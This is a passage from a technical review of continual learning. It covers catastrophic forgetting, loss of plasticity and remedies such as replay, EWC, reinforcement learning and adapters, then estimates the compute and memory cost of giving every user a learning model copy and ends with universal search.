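Afdideh and colleagues built a system that retrains a medical model as new patient data comes in, tests it on a fixed set of patients, and decides whether to approve it, send it to doctors for review or reject it. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which originally caught 72.3% of cases. When one retrained version caught only 70.2%, the system sent it for review. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the data and the figure fell to 42.8%, the system rejected the new version and raised an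 alarm about the model already in use. These trials show that the decision rules work as designed, though the researchers had set up the faults themselves.

Another test used real records to check whether the system could detect that patients came from a different hospital. It raised no false alarms, but it needed batches of about 500 patients to detect the change every time. Even then, it could detect only that the patients' measurements looked different, not a change in how those measurements relate to the illness. The sepsis model is small and quick to retrain, so computing time was not the main constraint. A hospital that admits 20 suitable patients a day would need 25 days to collect one batch of 500, whatever computer it used.

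## Whether a network can keep learning without forgetting

Even with good feedback and good tests, a company still has to change a network's weights without damaging what the network can already do. Training on a new task can ruin performance on an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and after a long series of tasks some networks become worse at learning anything new. A developer can avoid most of this by training a fresh network on all the old and new data together. That takes a lot of compute, so one question about each alternative is whether it does more than save compute.

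### How training on one task damages another

A tiny spam filter might have one weight for the word "winner" and one for "school". It scores a message by adding up the weights of the words in it. In the first task, messages that contain only "winner" are spam and should score 1. Training moves the "winner" weight from 0 to 1 and leaves the "school" weight at 0.

The second task consists of school newsletters, which contain both words and should score 0. They currently score 1. To reduce the squared error, the update rule changes the weight of every word in the message:

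change in weight = −step size × (score − target)

With a step size of 0.5, both weights fall by 0.5. The newsletters now score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is right, but the spam scores only 0.5. The newsletters contain no information about how to score spam. The filter had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 1 and −1 would have handled them, but training on newsletters alone stopped at a different solution.

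The same thing happens in large networks, where most weights contribute to many abilities. For example, in *CARVE* (2026), researchers trained one policy on two groups of cases in turn and tested it on the same 100 cases from each group after every stage. Successes on the first group rose from 16 to 80 with training, fell to 22 after training on the second group, and rose again to 75 after more training on the first. These figures come from a single sequence of training runs and could easily differ in another.

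A network can retain some knowledge of a task even when its score drops. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites experiments in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored lost abilities. How much survives probably depends on the case. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) measured how much faster a language model relearned facts it had largely forgotten. A new fact took about four update steps to learn, and earlier learning saved roughly 0.7 of a step, or 18%. Some trace of the old fact remained, but the model had to repeat most of the training.

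### Losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting in that the network does badly on the newest task, even with plenty of training on it, rather than on old ones. Psychologists described the effect around 2000, before modern deep learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough published demonstration. Rich Sutton, a co-author, bases his complaint about current models partly on this result.

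One experiment trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each task, the network went through 1,200 pictures 250 times and was then tested on 200 new pictures of the same two kinds. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, even though the tasks had not become harder.

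In related experiments, many of the network's units had stopped responding to almost all inputs, and others had become nearly identical.

Keeping the old data did not prevent this. In a second experiment, the network received five new image classes at a time, up to 100, and kept training on all the earlier ones. At first it beat a fresh network trained on the same images, because it had a head start. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A developer who keeps all the old data may therefore still need to retrain from random weights.

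Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy that takes little computation, which they call continual backpropagation. The training program occasionally picks the unit that contributes least to the rest of the network and resets it. The unit gets random incoming weights, so it can learn something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so the reset hardly disturbs what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, this meant about one reset every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment.

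Dohare and colleagues compared networks with between 100 and 10,000 units per layer on a simpler task. The largest lost the least plasticity but still lost some, so a hundredfold increase in width helped less than a small change to the software, which prevented the loss. The networks were all small by current standards, however, and the researchers explained that a study this systematic would be too expensive with large language models. It remains unclear how many updates a chatbot could take before it began to lose plasticity.

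Loss of plasticity and forgetting may need separate solutions. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a change to the units of a reinforcement learning network that reduced the loss of plasticity but did not resolve the forgetting.

### Replay and full retraining

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing old examples into the new training. Suppose that after its first newsletter, the two-word filter trains alternately on spam and newsletters. Each spam message raises the "winner" weight, and each newsletter lowers both weights. Every round removes a quarter of the remaining error on spam, so after ten rounds the spam scores 0.97 and the weights are close to 1 and −1.

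Replay works in large networks for the same reason, but the developer has to store the old data and train on it again. If each task takes one unit of compute and the developer retrains on everything whenever a new task arrives, ten tasks take 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 units instead of 10. A hundred tasks take 5,050 instead of 100.

For a language model, the difference in compute between training on new data alone and retraining from scratch is even larger. Training Chinchilla on a million tokens of new text would take about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Retraining it on that text and its original 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 million times as much. Dohare and colleagues note that developers usually retrain from scratch when they have a substantial amount of new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model.

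Partial replay takes much less compute than full replay. If the developer mixes in one old token for every new one, the update's compute only doubles. *State of Continual Learning in 2026* (2026), a researcher's blog post, rates a small store of old examples as one of the strongest and most stable methods under realistic memory limits. A small store can easily miss rare cases, though, and common ones tend to crowd them out.

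Compute matters most for this remedy. A company that had all its old data and very cheap chips could retrain from scratch every night and would have little need for a cleverer method. But compute cannot recover data that the company deleted for privacy reasons or never had room to store. It also doesn't determine how much weight to give the new data. A single correction from a user would have little effect among trillions of tokens, and repeating it thousands of times might make the model apply it where it doesn't belong.

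### Protecting the weights that matter

If the old data is gone, a developer can try to protect the weights that the old task relied on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

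L_B is the loss on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is the value it had after task A. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on task A would rise if weight i moved. λ sets the importance of task A relative to task B. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A.

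In the two-word filter, F is 1 for "winner" and 0 for "school", because "school" never appeared in the first task. The penalty therefore applies only to changes in the "winner" weight. The table compares this with no penalty and with an equal penalty on both weights, using λ = 2.

| Penalty during the second task | "Winner" weight | "School" weight | Spam score (should be 1) | Newsletter score (should be 0) |
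|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal on both weights | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| EWC | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the old task but kept the network from learning the new one properly. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned the new task and retained the old one.

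The researchers then trained one network on ten Atari video games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, because the network could never play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned to play several. The network also had a few weights reserved for each game, a program that identified the game being played, and a store of recent play, so the improvement was not due to the penalty alone.

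EWC needs little extra computation and stores about two extra numbers per weight. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed on altered handwritten digits that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows the learning of new tasks. According to the post on continual learning in 2026, penalties like EWC's often do worse than replay when a model must distinguish a growing number of classes.

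More compute would make EWC unnecessary wherever the old data still exists. A larger network also makes the penalty easier to satisfy, because more combinations of weights perform equally well and one that suits the new task is likely to lie near the old one. But size alone doesn't prevent forgetting. Even the two-word filter had enough capacity for both tasks, and it still forgot the first until something in its training protected that task.

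Training a separate adapter for each task gives stronger protection, because removing an adapter restores the old model exactly. The adapters can't overwrite each other, but the system has to choose the right one for each request, and the collection grows with every task. What the model learns in one adapter doesn't automatically help with other adapters' tasks. If a developer trains the same adapter on one task after another, the model can again forget the earlier tasks.

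A sparse update changes only a small subset of the existing weights. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025), a survey, describes an industrial system that selects these weights in advance and penalises large changes to them during use. The system stores only the changed weights, so it can run on very small hardware without growing over time. It uses this method because its hardware is limited, and a factory with a large server might not need it. According to the survey, researchers in this field usually account for memory but seldom for computation, which makes it hard to tell which methods use the fewest resources overall.

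### Learning from the model's own answers

A developer can also reduce forgetting by changing where the training examples come from. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate answers from another source, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training language models with about 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had reached similar scores on the new task. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the unrelated tests. A robot model trained to pick up a can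 showed a similar difference between the two methods.

Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measured closeness with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer y before training (p₀) and after it (p):

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln( p₀(y) / p(y) )

Suppose a question has one correct answer that a model can word in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards either wording, so the model keeps using the two in the same proportions. The examples for supervised fine-tuning happen to use only the wording the model rarely used.

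| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual wording | 60% | 83% | 3% |
| Correct, rare wording | 10% | 14% | 94% |
| Wrong | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.46 | 2.26 |

Both trained models are right 97% of the time, but supervised fine-tuning has moved the model much further, for no benefit.

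In a small test network, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58% in the small network, even when Shenfeld and colleagues counted changes to important weights more heavily, as EWC does. They also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. It only appeared to change fewer because the number format rounded tiny changes to zero. With a more precise format, the changes spread across the network and performance stayed the same.

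The small network forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning when the researchers trained it on the set of correct labels closest to its existing behaviour, so reinforcement learning was not essential. This agrees with the earlier comparison of eight updating methods, in which a model that stayed close to its own earlier answers kept its abilities across three tasks.

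This remedy takes extra compute to generate and grade answers, but it doesn't require the old data. It works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If one attempt in a thousand is right, the developer needs about a thousand attempts for each success, and cheaper chips would lower the cost of those attempts. The model would almost never produce an arbitrary new fact, such as a customer's account number, by chance, so it would have to get that fact from somewhere else.

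Nobody has established whether the pattern holds for the largest models, or why moving further on a new task damages performance on old ones. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls continual learning a major unsolved problem, and notes that researchers have not measured how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the difference between tasks.

### Training on the text a model is reading

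The remedies above protect old knowledge during ordinary training, whereas test-time training changes some of the weights while the model is handling a request. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to long documents. A standard transformer looks back over every earlier token each time it produces a new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. The paper's model looks back over only about the last 8,000 tokens and stores useful information from earlier text in its weights.

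About every 1,000 tokens, the model calculates how well it predicted them and adjusts weights in the last quarter of its layers. To protect earlier knowledge, each of these layers also has a second set of weights that stays fixed. The original training prepares the model for these updates by simulating them on many texts and adjusting the starting weights to improve the predictions that follow. In a small trial, the updates helped only slightly without this preparation, but with it the model nearly matched a transformer that had access to the whole text.

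The main experiment used models with 3 billion weights. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the new model predicted slightly better than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was very poor at recalling details, because its updates kept the gist of the text and lost most of the exact wording. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of that length, the standard transformer found it 99% of the time and the new model found it 6% of the time.

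More compute could replace much of this method, since the standard transformer, which needs more compute, gives nearly the same predictions and far better recall. But it might not replace the method entirely. In smaller models given texts of 8,000 tokens, the updates lowered the loss by 0.018 even when attention covered the whole text.

Test-time training changes a network's weights, but the changes do not last beyond the text, so *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a form of learning within the context window.

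### A model that writes its own study notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried to make such changes last. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in this experiment was a list of facts that follow from the passage. It then trains an adapter on the list and tests the model on the passage without showing it again. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write that kind of list in future. SEAL therefore improves part of its own learning method, but it doesn't change its training procedure, as a program that rewrites its own code could.

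The researchers used a model with 7 billion weights and passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test.

| Material used to train the model | Questions answered correctly without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's notes | 47.0% |

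Training on the passage alone barely helped, but restating its contents in several ways helped a lot, and the small model learned to write slightly more useful notes than a far larger one. In a second test on visual puzzles, SEAL chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. The researchers used only eight puzzles in this test, and picked them because they could be solved with well-chosen settings.

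When SEAL learned passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on its notes for 200 passages together, and it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, only about three points below the result for single passages. The model's weights could therefore hold most of what it had to learn, and joint training again avoided most of the forgetting.

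Compute was also a constraint. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it meant training and testing a model. SEAL used two rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage. These 500 tests would take four to six hours if they ran one after another. Faster chips would shorten this, but every passage also needed questions with known answers, which most of what an assistant reads at work doesn't have.

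*STABLE* (2025) adds a check to SEAL that measures the effect of each self-edit before accepting it, and rejects or scales down those that would cause too much forgetting. This also limits new learning, so the conflict between learning and forgetting remains.

### Weights that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, most of them at Google, think the network's design causes the problem. In a transformer, the context changes with every token, while the weights stay fixed after training. Their proposal, nested learning, adds levels that change at rates between these two extremes.

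The network contains a chain of blocks, each of which updates its weights on its own schedule, such as every 16, 256 or 4,096 tokens. The fastest block adapts to the current conversation, while the slowest averages over much more text and changes little. If the fastest block loses something useful, a slower one may still have it, and in some versions of the design the fastest block can recover it from there. Only a few blocks update at any moment, so the extra computation is modest.

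Behrouz and colleagues built a model on this principle, called Hope, and report promising results on learning a new language, distinguishing a growing number of classes, and answering questions about new documents. The design gives a plausible reason to expect slower forgetting, but it does not guarantee it. Even the slowest block eventually changes, and the schedule does not identify which of its contents matter.

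No independent replication of the main results appears to have come out by early December 2026. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) borrows the idea of fast and slow memory but builds both as stores of past prompts and responses. In its test, 47.7% of lookups found a usable stored response. Reusing responses saves computation but doesn't change the weights, so the paper doesn't test whether Hope's way of updating them prevents forgetting.

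Even with more compute, a system that has to learn during a conversation and keep what it learned would still need this kind of design, because full retraining is too slow. If a delay of a few weeks is acceptable, retraining on stored conversations could achieve much the same result.

### Maintenance records from Bosch

Most of these experiments use artificial sequences of tasks. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses real maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. Whenever a new configuration enters production, the model that predicts maintenance must learn from the new data while remaining accurate for older configurations that are still being made.

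The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, a way of making decisions that still work if the predictions are somewhat off. Continual learning predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, online learning, methods for adapting a model to new conditions, and a separate model for each configuration.

This is good evidence that remedies for forgetting can be worth money outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that they are better than retraining on the complete history, because that is not among the alternatives listed. Feuerriegel explains that manufacturers often can't retrain this way because their machines produce too much sensor data to keep. Cheaper storage and compute would make this less of an obstacle, and some factories might then prefer to retrain.

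Results may also differ between factories. *InCLAD* (2026), a test of continual learning for visual inspection, found that performance depends on the order and kind of changes on the production line as well as on the detector's design. It also warns that public datasets only partly reflect real production lines, which makes a five-year industrial record especially useful. The Bosch model learned about new products without forgetting the old ones, but its only task throughout the five years was predicting maintenance.

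## What it would cost to let every user's copy learn

Suppose a company had a training method that didn't damage a model's other abilities. It could then give every user of a chat assistant a private copy of the model that learns from them. The example below assumes a model with 70 billion weights, the size of Chinchilla, and a million tokens of new data per user, or about 750,000 words. Few people exchange that much text with an assistant in a year, but reported totals suggest that Meta's employees each generated around a million tokens of output a day, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

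### The arithmetic for one user

At about 6 FLOP per weight per token, one update takes

6 × 70 billion × 1 million = 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies use, can do about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If a training program sustains 40% of that, the update takes 17.5 minutes. Epoch AI lists the chip at $25,000. Spread over four years of constant use, that is 71 cents an hour, or about 21 cents for the update. Servers, buildings and electricity add to the cost, but the total is probably under a dollar.

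Training the model takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running it. A company that trained each user's copy once on everything it read and wrote for that user would therefore do about four times as much arithmetic in total as a company that only ran the model to answer questions.

### The arithmetic for 1.2 billion users

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Updating each user's copy once would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly the training compute of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI listed in mid-2026. It is also at least five times the training compute of most Claude models released in 2026, based on a figure from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

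At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using chips equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI used all of them for the updates, at the speed assumed above, one round would take 8.4 days. A monthly round would use more than a quarter of the fleet, and a weekly round would need more chips than OpenAI had. Training with 8-bit numbers, as leading developers now do, could halve the time, and OpenAI's fleet has grown since then. But OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and regular updates would take chips from one or the other.

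The total depends heavily on how much each user writes. If each wrote 10,000 tokens instead of a million, a round would take about two hours.

A shared model takes much less compute to update because it can learn from a sample of users. If the company trained one model on data from one user in a thousand, it would need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly less than the original training of Chinchilla. Cursor's Composer benefits from this. Sampling doesn't help private copies, because other people's conversations don't show what a particular user wants.

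### Memory for training and storage

A single H100 could not actually carry out the update, because the model does not fit in its 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights alone take up 140 GB. A typical training program also stores the latest correction to each weight (2 bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages of past corrections (4 bytes each). The total is

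16 bytes × 70 billion = 1.12 terabytes

or the full memory of 14 H100s, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Fourteen chips would share the arithmetic and finish in about 75 seconds, and could then start on the next user. Training memory therefore sets a minimum size for the machine, but it doesn't multiply with the number of users.

Storing a 140 GB copy of the model for each of 1.2 billion people would take 168 exabytes (an exabyte, or EB, is a billion gigabytes). TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) forecast that the world's makers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, would have capacity for about 40 EB in 2026. It put the fast memory used for AI in data centres at 3 EB.

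Most users are not active at any given moment, so their copies could be stored on cheaper disks. If one user in a hundred were active, their 12 million copies would need 1.7 EB of fast memory. That is about twice the memory of all the GB200 and GB300 racks, Nvidia's leading systems, that Epoch AI estimates the company had sold by the end of 2025. Each returning user would also have to wait 14 seconds for their 140 GB copy to be read from disk at 10 GB a second.

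Many recent models make the memory problem worse because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Each token passes through only some of the weights, which reduces the arithmetic, but a private copy still has to include all the weights. Kimi K2.6, an open model of this type, has a trillion weights and takes up 500 GB even at half a byte per weight.

### Why private copies lose the benefit of batching

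Even if a company could store every copy, it would struggle to run them. To produce each token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to its arithmetic circuits. The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, has 180 GB of memory and can read 8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. At that speed, reading 140 GB of weights takes 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.06 milliseconds. If the chip serves one person, its arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a forum post, gives a similar example in which a larger model runs on 20 H100s and uses about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity.

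Companies avoid this waste by batching, or processing many users' requests together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes about 6 milliseconds, still less than reading the weights takes, so the chip produces 100 tokens in the time it would take to produce one. This leaves out the memory that each conversation needs. For Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips, Epoch AI calculates that larger batches keep increasing output up to about 870 users if their requests are 8,000 tokens long, and up to about 130 if they are 25,000.

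Batching works only if users share weights. With 100 private copies, the company has to read 100 different sets of weights to produce 100 tokens. In this example, 12 million active users would need 12 million B200s, compared with 120,000 if they shared one model in batches of 100. An update costs less than a dollar, but the user then needs a hundred times as much hardware for every conversation. For one user, memory and serving are therefore bigger obstacles than the arithmetic of learning, although the arithmetic becomes an obstacle too if everyone's copy learns at once.

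### How adapters change the sum

Adapters remove most of the memory problem without any new hardware. The most common type is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a fixed table of weights W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The output for an input x is then

h = Wx + BAx

If d and k are both 8,192, W has 67 million weights. With r = 4, the two thin tables together have 65,536 weights, about 0.1% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 megabytes.

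LoRA adapters are usually around 1% of the size of the model, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), but their size varies a great deal between models. At the same rank of 64, *InfiniLoRA* (2026) fits 474 adapters into 100 GB for one model and only 16 for another, because adapters for mixture-of-experts models often include separate parts for each expert.

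At the other extreme, *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes a method that stores most of what it learns in shared weights and adds only 16 bytes per user. That is enough to select among styles or preferences already in the shared weights, but far too little to store the details of a user's job.

| What the company stores for each user | Size per user | Total for 1.2 billion users |
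|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 2 bytes per weight | 140 GB | 168 EB |
| Full copy, half a byte per weight | 35 GB | 42 EB |
| Adapter, 1% of the weights | 1.4 GB | 1.7 EB |
| Adapter, 0.1% of the weights | 140 megabytes | 0.17 EB |
| A thousand notes of 20 words | About 120 kilobytes | 0.00014 EB |
| Personal code of 16 bytes | 16 bytes | 19 GB in total |

Users with different adapters can also share a batch if the company keeps W shared and calculates BAx separately for each user, as *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) explains. With r = 4, this adds about 0.1% to the arithmetic. The company could instead add BA to W in advance, which avoids the extra arithmetic but gives each user a private copy of the weights again.

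The chip still has to read every adapter in the batch. For 100 users, 0.1% adapters add 14 GB, or 10% more reading. 1% adapters add 140 GB, which doubles the reading, and they no longer fit on a B200 alongside the model. *InfiniLoRA* also notes that adapters compete for memory with the users' conversations, and that requests have to wait when their adapter is not loaded. Batches can mix different types of adapter with only a modest slowdown. In *Scute* (2026), a mix of four or five types took 5% to 17% longer to generate text than LoRA alone, though the test used simulated customers and a model with only 8 billion weights.

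Adapters save much less of the arithmetic. Of the 6 FLOP per weight per token, about 2 are used to run the model, 2 to trace the error back through its layers, and 2 to work out how each weight should change. An adapter lets the program skip nearly all of the last part, but the program still has to send every token forwards and backwards through the whole model. This cuts the update for one user from about 18 minutes to 12, and a round of updates for all 1.2 billion users from 8.4 days on OpenAI's fleet to 5.6.

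Hardware is a good explanation for why nobody gives each user a full private copy of the model, but a much weaker one for why the leading chat assistants don't offer even paying customers an adapter that learns. A company could afford to offer adapters by updating them less often, training them on only the most informative conversations, or limiting them to paying customers.

### Chip growth and the memory shortage

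The arithmetic also requires a shrinking share of the computing capacity that companies own. The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a company's fleet grew 2.5 times a year, a round of full updates that took 8.4 days would take 1.3 days two years later. However, Epoch AI also estimates that the number of tokens people request has been growing about tenfold a year, so there is already plenty of other demand for the new chips.

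DRAM production grows far more slowly, by 10% to 15% a year in TrendForce's figures. At that rate, annual output would take 10 to 15 years to rise from 40 EB to the 168 EB that private copies would fill. AI companies can get a larger share of it, but that leaves much less for other buyers, because high-bandwidth memory, the fast type next to AI chips, uses about four times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. AI chips already used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so further growth has to come from new factories or from lines that now make memory for phones and PCs.

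This competition has led to a severe shortage. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The average price must therefore have been about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier. The market research firm IDC (2026) blames both demand from AI data centres and manufacturers that have put profit ahead of expansion. It expects supply to fall short in important parts of the market beyond 2027.

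The DRAM shortage makes private copies of the model even less practical, but it is only a minor obstacle to small adapters. Even if a company kept an adapter 0.1% the size of the model in DRAM at all times for each of its 1.2 billion users, the adapters would take up 0.4% of the world's annual DRAM output.

### Phones and robots

Learning on the user's own device avoids several of these problems. A phone stores only its owner's copy and serves only one person, so there is no batching across users to lose. The model has to be much smaller, though. Training all the weights of a 3-billion-weight model takes 48 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, and even expensive phones usually have 12 to 16 GB. Compressing the base model to half a byte per weight and training only an adapter with 0.1% as many weights reduces this to about 1.6 GB plus working space.

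Learning from a million tokens would then take 4 × 3 billion × 1 million, or 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. A phone that sustained 10^12 FLOP/s would need 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 5 watts, that would use about 17 watt-hours, most of a full battery, so the phone would have to train the model overnight while charging. Gboard's much smaller models, with at most 10 million weights, would need about a minute for full training on the same amount of text.

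Phones with more memory would make this easier, but the memory shortage is making such phones less likely. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that quarter's record 22% fall in shipments to memory costs. IDC expects the average phone to cost 16.5% more in 2027, according to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026).

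A robot can carry a larger battery and more memory than a phone, but it also takes in more data. Suppose its policy has 3 billion weights and processes 500 tokens of camera images five times a second. An hour of experience is then 9 million tokens, and training on it once takes 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 7 minutes on an H100. An onboard computer a tenth as fast would need 68 minutes, so it could not keep up with the incoming data even if it did nothing else.

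A fleet that sends its data to a server doesn't have this problem. Eleven H100s could keep up with 96 robots, the largest number in the fleet experiments described earlier, if they trained on each hour of experience once. Those eleven chips would cost about $275,000 at Epoch AI's price, probably less than the robots. Reinforcement learning often goes over the same data many times, which would multiply the number of chips needed.

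## General self-improvement methods, in theory and in working programs

Every update described above uses a training rule that people designed. A general self-improving system would have to find better rules, or better programs of any kind, without human help. Mathematicians have defined several software methods for doing this and proved that they work on a vast range of problems, but running them would take far more computation than anyone has. Since 2025, researchers have also built programs that rewrite their own code or discover new algorithms at an affordable cost. These programs are much less general, because they work only where people have supplied a way to score the results.

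### Universal search

Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, runs every possible program side by side. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the method with an example of two programs that might each solve a problem, where nobody knows which is faster. A computer that runs both at half speed will have the answer in at most twice the time the faster program needs.

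Levin search divides computing time among programs according to their length. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l), so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The computer checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one. An ordinary computer can do this in rounds, as *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains. With a budget of t steps, it runs each program of up to log₂ t bits for its share of the budget, then doubles the budget and starts again.

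Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, states the guarantee. If a program p solves the problem, universal search solves it within

2^(length of p) × (running time of p + time to check the answer)

This result holds even for the fastest program, even if nobody has discovered it. The result assumes that a computer can check answers quickly, as it can with the factors of a large number. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet this assumption, because a computer can't quickly check that a way of behaving is the best one.

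Computer scientists call the method optimal because the factor of 2^(length of p) stays the same however large the problem gets, but this optimality can have little practical value. If the fastest algorithm for a problem takes 10,000 bits to write down, universal search may be slower by a factor of up to 2^10,000, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

### How many bits a faster computer buys

The table shows how long universal search could take to find programs of different lengths on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, ignoring the time to check answers. That speed is roughly equal to a thousand H100 chips if one step counts as one FLOP.

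| Length of the program | If the program runs in one step | If it runs in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | About 1 second | 13 days |
| 70 bits | 20 minutes | 37 years |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40,000 years | 40 billion years |

A thousand times more compute extends the search by about ten bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. If computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year, as Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips together, the search gains about 1.7 bits a year. Going from 60 bits to 100 would take 23 years at that rate.

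A hundred bits is very little. The spam filter's update rule, written as tersely as possible, is

w+=.002*(y-p)

These 13 characters take up 104 bits at the usual 8 bits each, and the search could take 640,000 years to find them even if every candidate ran in a single step. In a special language with only 32 symbols, each character would take 5 bits and the whole rule 65, which would cut the search to 37 seconds. A computer 550 billion times faster would save the same amount of time. But whoever chose those 32 symbols, including w, y and p, had already solved part of the problem.

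According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made universal search practical for some problems by choosing the language carefully, setting easy problems before hard ones, and reusing parts of earlier solutions. *The New AI* describes a version that, after each success, adjusts the share of time each candidate program gets. Suppose the search has found a 100-bit program and can now call it with a 10-bit name. If a new problem needs the old program plus 40 more bits, the search must find only 50 bits instead of 140, which takes about a millisecond instead of 40 million billion years. When problems have something in common, learning from one to the next helps far more than better hardware does.

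Hutter found another way to avoid the multiplying factor. His algorithm starts from an exact definition of the problem and divides its time among three jobs:

- 10% goes to listing all possible proofs and looking for any which show that some program solves the problem within a known time limit.
- 10% goes to calculating those time limits for the case at hand.
- 80% goes to running whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit.

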